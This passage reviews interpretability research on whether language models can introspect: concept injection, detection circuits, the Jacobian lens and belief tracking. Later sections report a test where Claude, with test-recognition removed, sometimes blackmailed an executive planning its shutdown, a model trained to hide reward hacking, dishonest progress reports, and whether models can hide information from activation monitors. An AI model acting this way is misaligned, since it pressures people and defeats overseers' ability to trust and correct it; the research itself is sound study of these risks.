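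Base models said they detected an injected thought about as often without an injection as with one, so post-training seems to matter. It can also lead to false reports, as some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests often reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

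- Accuracy: the description is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: this influence doesn't pass through text that the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state, and doesn't just translate the state into words.

He explains the last criterion with an example. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" because the stimulation has made that word the most likely. The answer is correct and depends on the internal state, but the model had not recognised anything about its state before it produced the word.

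This is why Lindsey asked whether the model detected a thought rather than what it was thinking about. A tendency to say "bread" doesn't by itself lead to the answer "yes", so the model must compute something further, such as whether bread fits the conversation. Lindsey regards this as only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion and says he did not find the metacognitive representation itself.

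### Thoughts, text and intentions

An injection might work by making the model misread its prompt, as if the word "bread" had been in the text. To check this, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, such as one about a ticking clock. He then either asked which word it was thinking about or told it to repeat the sentence. All the Claude models he tested did both far more often than chance, so the injection had not simply replaced what they read. But unlike the yes-or-no question, asking for a word doesn't guard against the possibility that the injection only made the model more likely to say "bread". Success also depended on the wording, and the Opus models did much worse when Lindsey left out the instruction to answer immediately.

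In his next experiment, Lindsey did not mention injected thoughts to Claude. He asked it which word a sentence brought to mind, wrote an unrelated word such as "bread" as its reply, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually said that it was an accident. When he repeated the exchange but injected the concept of bread while Claude read the original sentence, it accepted the word as its own more often. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect, and injecting bread after the forced reply did not make Claude more likely to accept the word.

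Claude therefore seems to compare the word in its reply with a trace of what it had been about to say. This is evidence of a useful form of self-monitoring that the experimenter did not ask for. The model also sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind, which shows how easily confabulation can accompany this self-monitoring. The injection worked best slightly over halfway through the network, earlier than in the other experiments, which suggests that the model doesn't use a single mechanism for all these tasks.

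Finally, Lindsey tested control. He told Claude to write a given sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them, and measured how closely its activations pointed in the direction of the aquarium vector:

similarity = (**h** · **v**) / (|**h**| |**v**|)

The similarity was higher when the model was told to think about aquariums than when it was told not to, though it usually stayed above its normal level even in the second case. Promising a reward for thinking about them had much the same effect as an instruction to do so. Every model showed a difference between the two instructions, and it was often larger in older models. In newer models such as Opus 4.1, the representation of the concept faded by the last layer, so the model could represent aquariums without becoming more likely to mention them.

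This result doesn't establish premise 4 of the threshold argument, because ordinary attention to the word "aquariums" in the instruction could carry it into the sentence the model is writing. Lindsey himself says the result may not require introspection.

He also cautions that he used few prompts, that the vectors may mean something to the model besides the intended concept, and that injection creates a situation models never meet in training or use. He adds that only the detection and the name of the concept can be checked, so when Claude said that a thought felt intense or out of place, it may have been making that up.

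### Whether injection only makes models say yes

An injection might simply push a model towards "yes", whatever the question. Researchers can measure such a push through the model's logits, the scores that it computes for each token before turning them into probabilities. They take the difference

Δ = logit("yes") − logit("no")

with and without the injection, for the question about thoughts and for unrelated questions such as whether people can breathe underwater. If Δ rises equally for both, the model hasn't detected anything.

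Hahami and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that such a general push accounted for all the apparent detection on yes-or-no questions in Llama-3.1-8B. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports the same result for that model, but adds that the problem may not arise in a model as large as Claude Opus 4. The forum post *Introspection or confusion?* also attributes the effect in small models to noise from the injection.

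Lindsey had tried the same injections with 20 unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and Claude did not say yes more often. This rules out a strong push toward yes, but the test could have missed a weak one, which might change only doubtful answers, because most of the questions had obvious answers. He also considered whether Claude might say yes as a pretext for talking about the injected concept. When he invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of the injections.

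### A signal that the prompt can bring out

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose words they had fixed in advance. They removed the injection before asking the model about it. A language model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has processed and reuses them when it processes later ones, so by the time of the question, these stored results were the only trace of the injection available to the model. The researchers then measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes".

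When they told the model only that concepts might have been injected into its activations, this probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a document that explained how a model could retrieve information from its earlier states and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. If the document had merely made the model more agreeable, false alarms should have risen by much more than 0.6 percentage points.

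The signal was present in the network even when it didn't show in the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to estimate roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. Around layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%, but the last two or three layers lowered it again. A test based only on the model's answers could therefore underestimate what the model has detected.

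The researchers also tested whether the model could identify the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. With the best prompt, the model's choice carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. At one late layer, it identified programming 99.9% of the time, death 89% and truth 86%, but never cats or bread. In the detection test, injecting vectors of random noise barely shifted the model towards "yes".

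Injection hardly changed the responses to control questions with obvious answers, but it raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points for control questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, this increase was larger than the increase for the question about injection. Some of the apparent detection may therefore reflect uncertainty.

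The prompt's wording also has strange effects. Accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the rate of correct denials, so guessing gives 50%. With the document about introspection, accuracy was 70% when the prompt correctly described the injection, but 84% when it falsely said that someone had retrained the model's weights. It also reached 84% when the prompt only asked whether a concept seemed salient and the document was meaningless filler. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, whereas the larger Qwen2.5-72B reached 89% with it. The document can bring out a hidden ability, but not reliably across models, and even a model that notices something may have little idea of what the researchers did to it.

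### Noticing without knowing what

A model could name an injected concept without having noticed it. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer, including the claim to have detected a thought, and left the model to fill in the word. One model ranked the injected word first for 49 of 101 concepts and another for 93 of 99. Because the researchers had written the claim of detection themselves, these results don't show that the models detected the injection. The injection could have raised the word's probability directly, which researchers call causal bypassing.

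Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tried to separate detecting an injected concept from identifying it. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%. The rate of correct identification never exceeded 14% in Qwen or 13% in Llama. Neither model reported a thought in the few dozen trials without an injection.

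"Apple" was the most common wrong guess in both models, making up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. The other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. The models seem to have detected that something was unusual and then filled in a typical word. If they had partly identified the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it, such as "river" for "ocean".

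Three further experiments support this interpretation. In one, Lederman and Mahowald placed the injected word in the model's earlier reply, where the model could read it. At the layer with the largest gain, correct identification in Qwen rose from 6% to 24%, while the largest gain in detection was from 23% to 34%. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, correct identification dropped sharply but detection did not. The models also needed more text to arrive at the right concept than at a wrong one, possibly because the continuing injection took time to override the default guess.

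Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, who may sense that something has affected them and then invent an account of what it was. A single sentence from a model can therefore be partly introspective and partly confabulated. A model that reports "I detect an injected thought about apples" may be right that a thought was injected but wrong that it was about apples.

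Their own controls make even the first half less certain. At many layers, the injected models were just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. Lederman and Mahowald therefore relied on layers where the models seldom said this about another model, and they now consider their earlier analysis of this control incomplete. At one of these settings, Qwen still claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, and 16% of the time to detect Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect thoughts in itself more often than it made any of these other claims, so some effect remained.

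Pearson-Vogel and colleagues disagree about content, because in Qwen-32B the prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (a correlation of 0.68), though they found no significant correlation in the two larger models. Lederman and Mahowald object that the experiment doesn't clearly distinguish recognising a concept from merely being more likely to choose its name.

Whether an experiment succeeds can depend on whether it counts detecting a thought, naming it, or both. A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports no success on the same Llama model when it had to both detect the thought and name it. The post's author notes that this is a high bar if models sense an anomaly but not its content.

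### Two conditions for a test of introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that none of this yet establishes introspection in a strong sense. They say a test must require privileged access, so that nobody could find the answer from the input alone. It must also require second-order computation, meaning the model forms a representation of one of its own representations, such as "this answer was a guess". The second condition is needed because every computation in a language model uses its internal states. A model that classifies a review as favourable uses its representation of the review, but nobody would call that introspection.

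A good score can't establish the second condition. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could detect injections very reliably, but it would be closer to a smoke alarm than to self-reflection. They want tests in which simple detection and self-reflection would lead to different answers, and ultimately evidence from inside the network. They count the detection circuit described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* as a first step.

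#### Classifying one's own activations

They first re-examined a method from *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). Ji-An and colleagues adapted it from neurofeedback, in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and learn to regulate it. The researchers choose a direction in the model's activations, such as one that separates moral from immoral actions, and label each sentence 0 or 1 according to where the model's activations fall along that direction. The model then reads a series of labelled sentences and has to predict the label of a new one. Ji-An and colleagues found that models could often learn to do this.

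But the labels depend on activations, which depend on the sentences. If every sentence about kindness has the label 1, the model can learn to predict the label by recognising kindness, without any special access to its activations. Singh and colleagues tested for this in two ways.

Singh and colleagues first assigned the moral labels to the sentences at random and used them to find a new direction. The activations still completely determined the labels derived from this direction, but those labels no longer corresponded to anything obvious in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. They also tested directions that Ji-An's group had found without using moral labels. Simple classifiers trained only on the sentences' initial representations, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat the model's predictions.

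Singh and colleagues also examined *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, 2026), in which a model reads a prompt that conflicts with what it has learned. For instance, the model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, and the prompt presents evidence for Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly the model represented each answer across its layers, sorted these strengths into three groups, and had the model predict the group from 30 examples. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that saw only a pair of names, such as France and Rome, and nothing about the conflict.

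| What had to be predicted | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of a classifier that saw two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, strength of the true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, strength of the false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of the true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of the false answer | 42% | 50% |

The names may reveal the answer because models hold firmer beliefs about places that their training text mentions often. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had also injected the false answer and found that the model's predictions changed accordingly. Singh and colleagues reply that this would happen even if the model were only computing something from the two names, because the injection would disturb that computation.

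These results show that the tests did not require privileged access. They don't show that the models lacked it, since a classifier that does as well as a model may work differently. Failure on a random direction is also only weak evidence against privileged access, because people can't report the state of an arbitrary set of their neurons either.

#### Manipulating only the prompt

Concept injection meets the first condition, because the input contains no trace of the injection. Singh and colleagues object to what researchers infer from it. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a model that could only tell when something was unusual would get the same score as one that recognised interference with its activations.

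They therefore added what they call a gaslight condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, but injected nothing. When the only answer options were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false alarms in ordinary trials and a fair number of correct detections. But both models often classified the gaslight prompts as injections.

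The researchers then offered a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama did little better than guessing and chose the injected thought too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B likewise largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options and failed with three. Qwen2.5-72B hardly ever reported an intervention. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter its activations, so we don't know whether Claude, which has the best-known result, would pass.

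The critique works well against the claim that these models recognise interference with their activations. It is less decisive against introspection in general, because a manipulated prompt changes the activations too. A model that has just read that it is obsessed with volcanoes probably does represent volcanoes unusually strongly, so the model could be right when it reports an odd thought about volcanoes, but wrong about the cause. Similarly, someone can know that she has a tune in her head without remembering where she heard it. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine self-monitor might not know where its states came from, and they conclude only that the existing tests don't establish introspection.

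They also disagree with Lindsey less than it appears. He had already suggested anomaly detection as a possible mechanism, and he said he had not demonstrated the metacognitive representation that his fourth criterion requires.

### Saying where the change was made

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a test with these objections in mind. The prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of these words or at none, and the model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none". A general tendency to say yes doesn't help it choose among ten positions. The researchers read the answer from the model's scores for its first token, before it has written anything from which it could infer the injection. This also means they don't need another model to judge the answer.

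The table gives averages over six sets of labels. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Found the injected position | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Hahami's group had found only a general push towards "yes" in Llama-3.1-8B. Zou and colleagues note that the group also tried harder versions with ten sentences, and that the objection does not explain all of the models' success there. Yes-or-no questions can therefore hide an ability as well as make a model seem to have one it lacks.

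When Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same size, the models found the position less often than they would have by guessing, so a disturbance of that size was not enough on its own. Success also stayed low when the researchers injected nothing and instead put the concept's name in the list as an ordinary word. The models were therefore not responding to just any disturbance or odd word, which is partial evidence against a wholly generic alarm. However, a stray word in a list is a much gentler manipulation than an instruction to be obsessed with something.

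The scores somewhat overstate how well the models do on concepts in general, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Llama was also unreliable when its internal state had not been changed. It correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time when the labels were digits in shuffled order.

The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. Zou and colleagues hold that detecting an internal change is introspective if the report depends on the change, doesn't pass through written text and doesn't translate the change directly into an answer. For them, anomaly detection can be a form of introspection, not a rival explanation. Singh and colleagues reserve the word for something closer to thinking about one's thoughts.

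Training can make detection far more reliable. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used a model trained to notice injections to check its method of measurement. On vectors it had not seen in training, the model scored 5.15 on *d*′, a measure that combines correct detections with false alarms. A detector that caught 99.5% of injections and raised a false alarm in 0.5% of ordinary trials would have about this score. Singh and colleagues did not consider such models, because training may add a mechanism for this one task and tell us little about what models can do without that training. Detection also matters in practice, because developers sometimes inject vectors to change how a model behaves. A model may notice the change and go along with it anyway, since Zou and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa in which noticing an injection and resisting it were separate abilities.

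### Learning to change an activation from its score

Ji-An's group also tested whether a model could control its activations. They showed it sentences with their labels, then told it to imitate one of the labels, and its activations moved in the corresponding direction. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that the model only had to write another sentence of the same kind. A sentence about helping a stranger will produce activations typical of moral sentences even if the model doesn't try to control them. Ji-An's group had also run a version that replaced the model's sentence with a fixed one, but the model could still have been planning a moral sentence while it processed the replacement.

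Aoki and colleagues brought the method closer to experiments with people. In some of these, a participant sees a circle that grows when her brain activity resembles a pattern the experimenters chose. She tries to enlarge the circle without knowing the pattern. The researchers gave language models a score instead of a circle. They told the model to repeat one fixed sentence and maximise its score, without telling it what the score measured. A classifier read the model's activations during the sentence and estimated the probability *p* of positive sentiment. The score was 100*p*, rounded down. In a second condition, they subtracted this score from 100, so that negative activations scored higher, and in a third, the scores were random.

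An outsider who sees only the repeated sentence and the numbers can't tell what earns points. The model could in principle find out by varying its activations and watching the score, as the participant does with the circle. Each session lasted 50 turns. The researchers tested four Llama and Qwen models at five depths, and also ran versions where the score measured moral acceptability or truth instead of sentiment. They evaluated both the activations and the model's own judgement of the sentence, making 120 comparisons.

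In 45 of these, the reward produced a statistically significant shift in the right direction. But the effects were inconsistent and small, always less than half a standard deviation in the activations. One model, Qwen3-8B, accounted for 19 of the 45. In the sentiment test at the middle layer, positivity rose over the session whichever way the researchers calculated the score. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not demonstrate reliable control, and suggest that current models may be less able to hide information from monitors of their activations than earlier work implied. They add that failing such a demanding test doesn't prove that the models lack the ability.

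Even the successes may not all reflect control. Of the 45, 24 came from the sentiment test, where reading a high score could itself make the model's activations more positive, and reading a low score could make them more negative. If the activations drifted towards the positive, the score would rise under the first rule and fall under the reversed rule. The activations under the two rules could then diverge even if the model had learned nothing about what earned points. Researchers could check this by showing the model scores recorded in a different session. If the activations still diverged, the scores alone would explain the effect.

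## What has been found inside the networks

When a model reports an injected thought, the report alone doesn't show what produced it. The injection may have made the model more likely to answer "yes", triggered a simple detector for unusual activity, or led the model to represent more fully that its state was unusual. Researchers can narrow down these possibilities by tracing the injection's effects through the network and altering individual parts along the way.

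### The circuit behind a detection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and examined what the later layers did. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which does further computation on each token separately. No single attention head mattered much. But when the researchers replaced the output of the MLP at layer 45 with its usual output, the model's detection rate for the injected concepts fell from 39% to 24%.

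The raw numbers in an MLP are hard to interpret, so they used transcoders, which re-express its computation as a large set of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as geological terms. Two kinds turned out to matter:

- Gate features push the model towards answering "No". They are most active when nobody has injected anything.
- Evidence carriers lie mostly in the layers just after the injection. They become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates.

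In an ordinary trial, the gates stay active and the model denies detecting anything. An injection activates the carriers, which reduce the gates' activity, and the model stops giving its default "No". The gates respond more to the size of the disturbance than to its direction, since adding a concept vector and subtracting it both reduce their activity. A single feature could not easily respond this way, but there are hundreds of thousands of carriers, each responding to a particular kind of disturbance.

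Resetting the gates to their normal values during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the values they take during an injection into ordinary trials made Gemma report an injected thought up to 25% of the time, although nothing had been injected. The gates are therefore necessary for most detections and partly sufficient. The evidence for the carriers is more diffuse. Removing all of them roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, but removing only the top-ranked ones had little effect on detection.

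These results count against the idea that an injection simply pushes the model towards "yes". The features that most strongly promoted "Yes" had no causal effect. Macar and colleagues also tested whether detection depended on a single direction in the activations. If it did, injecting the difference between two concepts (A − B) and injecting its opposite (B − A) could not both trigger a detection. Both did for 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

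Naming the concept and detecting the disturbance depend on largely different parts of the network. When the gates were reset and Gemma's response already included the claim of detection, it still named the concept 46% of the time, compared with 58% before. This gives Lederman and Mahowald's finding a mechanism in the network, because a model can detect a disturbance through one route and fail to identify it through another.

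The circuit is more elaborate than the rule Singh and colleagues imagined, which fires whenever activations exceed a certain size, but it is still a kind of alarm. Many of the gates are also active in ordinary text around negative answers, so they probably contribute to denials in general. Nothing in the circuit shows that the model represents the disturbance as a thought of its own. It is also unclear what the carriers and gates do in normal use, when nobody injects vectors.

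### How post-training creates the ability and hides it

The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one, so its answers were no help in telling whether a thought had been injected. To find out when this changes, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published a copy from each stage of training. After pre-training, OLMo learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Its false alarms fell to almost zero only after DPO.

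The researchers then took the copy from before DPO and trained it further in different ways. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

| Further training | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO on shuffled data | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The effect comes from comparing answers rather than from their subject matter, since preference data from any one domain produced some of it and no domain was essential. The model apparently did not have to be taught anything about introspection. Macar and colleagues do not know why comparing answers has this result, and the gain is small. OLMo's official DPO version both detected and named the injected concept in only 3.5% of trials.

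The paper's abstract says that the circuit is absent in base models, but the detailed results show the most important gate's characteristic pattern in the base version of Gemma too, though much more weakly.

Post-training also holds the ability back. It teaches assistants to decline some requests, and a single direction in the activations largely controls these refusals. When the researchers removed that direction from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that learning to refuse also teaches models to deny having thoughts. At those rates, if one conversation in a hundred contained an injection, only about 8% of the altered model's alarms would be correct. Removing the direction would also make the model more willing to help with harmful requests.

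The researchers got better results from a gentler change, which was to train one fixed vector on 400 concepts and add it to Gemma's activations in every trial. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised detection by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. It seems to have made the model's reports more assertive without adding new mechanisms. This matters for the threshold claim because a sudden jump in a measured ability may mean only that someone has found a better way to bring it out.

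### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) starts from the broader question of which internal representations a model can put into words. The logit lens, which Pearson-Vogel's group used, is unreliable in earlier layers because they encode information differently from the last layer.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, adds a translation between the two. Imagine nudging one of the numbers at layer ℓ very slightly and recording how much each number in the final layer changes, at the same token and at later ones. Mathematicians call the full table of these rates of change a Jacobian. The researchers computed it for a thousand texts and took the average:

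*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂**h**(final) / ∂**h**(ℓ)

To read the activations **h** at layer ℓ, they multiply them by this table and then apply the usual output step:

lens(**h**) = softmax( *W* · norm( *J*(ℓ) **h** ) )

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, *W* turns them into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that these activations tend to make the model output, now or later. Because a pattern might lead to the word "bread" in one text through some accident of context, the method averages over many texts to pick out patterns that lead to "bread" in general.

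Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. Typically about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once, and the researchers use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from such small sets. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Its contents become meaningful about a third of the way through the network, and in the last few layers the next word of the output replaces them.

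### What the J-space is for

The lens is designed to find what a model could say, so it isn't surprising that changing the J-space changes what the model says. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used for most tests, thought of a sport and named soccer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, it named rugby. In a more informative test, Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors like Lindsey's into a small part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the small part brought the new word into the model's top five candidates in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

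The J-space also carries steps of reasoning that never appear in the text. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-lens along the way. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time.

Much of what a model does bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Similarly, Claude tracks the length of a line to break it at the right place, but the number enters the J-space only if a question requires it.

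This may explain why models confabulate about their own processes. If a report draws on the J-space and the process ran outside it, the model has to reconstruct what happened, much as an observer would. Earlier work at Anthropic found that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it added them.

Even a false report can have an internal source. The researchers wrote the start of an answer in which Claude claimed to have detected an injected thought, although none had been injected. Claude's most likely next word was "elephant", which had already appeared in the J-lens while Claude was reading the question. Lederman and Mahowald's models may have produced "apple" in a similar way.

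### The assistant's point of view

A base model already has a J-space, but it doesn't favour any one character's perspective until post-training. Gurnee and colleagues gave both versions of a model a message from someone whose pain had gone after they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. While reading the message, the post-trained model had "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in its J-space, whereas the base model had words such as "pain" and "feels". Both gave similar answers, but the base model tended to represent the assistant's reaction only once the assistant's turn had begun.

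The post-trained model also shows signs of monitoring its own conduct. When it plays another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appear in the J-space just before it speaks. In another test, the researchers asked Claude to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the option it liked less as its answer. "BUT" immediately appeared in the J-space, far more strongly than when they had written a plain factual error. The monitoring had no visible effect on what Claude did, however. In 88% of cases, it went on to argue for the option it liked less.

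When a model was told not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, the concept nearly always appeared inside the network anyway. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. These words never appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret them as the model's appraisal of its own thinking, but concede that the instruction itself might produce them. Comparing successful and failed suppression would help settle the question, but these prompts produced hardly any successes.

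### Removing the recognition of a test

In one safety test, Claude had access to a company's email and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before Claude wrote anything, "leverage" and "threat" appeared in its J-space, and so did "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 tokens that suggest the situation isn't real, such as "simulation" and "testing". The share of runs in which Claude said in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

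So Claude's recognition of the test was one cause of its good behaviour, which supports the third premise of the threshold argument. It was not the main cause, since Claude still declined in 93% of runs with the intervention, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong. The intervention may also have done more than hide the test, because a model without ready access to the concepts "fake" and "hypothetical" might be more inclined to believe everything it reads, including the threat to itself.

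The lens can also detect aims that a model conceals. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it did so. At the start of the model's answers, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" beside words such as "assistant" and "chat", even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. The lens never showed the first two words in a comparison model without this training, and the logit lens did not detect them in the trained model.

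If a model reasons with things it could say, training it to say different things about its conduct should change the conduct. To test this, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one. They then placed it in situations where an agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report without interrupting to request a reflection. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for words related to ethics and reflection from its internal states raised the score to 0.22. The researchers changed the model's internal states themselves, so the result does not show that a model could deliberately change its own.

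The researchers do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch a dangerous plan. A well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as Claude's Spanish did. The lens can identify only concepts with a single-token name, and some of its readings make no sense. It lists words without showing how they are related, so "reward" next to "assistant" need not mean that the model represents itself as seeking reward. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, whose activations outsiders cannot examine.

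### Two neuroscientists on the J-space

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in people, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's main proponents, responded to the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They distinguish global availability, where any process can use a piece of information, from self-monitoring, where a system gathers information about itself and reasons with it. They see clear evidence of global availability in Claude but only preliminary signs of self-monitoring, which seem to come with post-training.

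The distinction between having a workspace and having a self-model is useful whatever one thinks about consciousness. A system can have a workspace without a model of itself in it, as the base model apparently does. Dehaene and Naccache want to know whether the J-space also encodes Claude's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge. An answer would connect research on the J-space to the calibration tests.

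They also note that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of particular conversations, so they doubt that it has any sense of being the same self over time. They add that its computation for each token runs through the layers once, without the loops that sustain activity in a brain, although writing text and reading it back may partly make up for this. Both have a stake in the findings, which support their own theory, and Anthropic ran some of the experiments at their suggestion.

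### How models keep track of what characters believe

Behavioural tests could not show whether a model that passes a false-belief task represents the character's belief. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for such representations in Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk, with or without Noor seeing. The model then reads a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". The researchers trained simple classifiers on the output of each attention head to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

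Many heads carried information about the true state of the milk. Most carried none about Noor's belief, but a small group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy. A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also shifted the activity of these heads in the direction that represents "Noor believes this, but it is false". The table shows how this affected the answers of Mistral and a second model. *D* is again the sum of the two scores minus 1, a rough measure of how much the answer depends on what the character saw.

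| Model | True-belief stories correct | False-belief stories correct | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 0.28 |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 0.37 |

Steering in random directions changed almost nothing. *D* rose in both models, so the steering did more than make them assume that people are mistaken. But the share of stories for which DeepSeek answered both versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%. The direction that worked for beliefs also helped Mistral predict what a character with a false belief would do, raising its score from 30% to 40%.

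*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes the steps a language model takes to track what characters believe. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. As the model reads, it labels each character, container and drink by its order in the story, and stores the labels of a matching character, container and drink together. When asked what Bob thinks is in the bottle, the model looks back to where the labels for Bob and the bottle are stored, retrieves the drink's label, and uses it to look up the drink. If the story says that Bob can see Carla, another label lets the model add what Carla did to what Bob believes.

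This is a real record of who knows what, unlike a rule that gives the original place whenever the question contains "thinks". It also depends on the story making clear who can see whom, which may partly explain why transparent bags caused so much trouble.

Similar representations exist in models that process images and video. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found attention heads from which a simple classifier could identify a character's belief. In *Video-Only ToM* (2026), the heads most sensitive to theory-of-mind tasks lay mainly in the middle layers, as in Mistral.

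### Whether self and other share machinery

The title of Zhu and colleagues' paper refers to beliefs of "self and others", where "self" means the view of a reader who knows everything in the story. A model that represents both Noor's belief and the fact that the jug contains almond milk has separated belief from reality, which is an important part of theory of mind. It has not represented anything about itself, though, because that fact is about the jug.

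Better evidence comes from work on how models represent the assistant. Gurnee and colleagues cite a study by Nicholas Sofroniew and others, which found that the same internal directions encoded an emotion whether it belonged to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. Lu and colleagues found that models represent the assistant with much the same mechanisms as other characters. Gurnee's own group asked Claude to describe its experience and then removed the most active J-space directions. Claude's descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical, and so did its descriptions of a person waiting by the phone for bad news.

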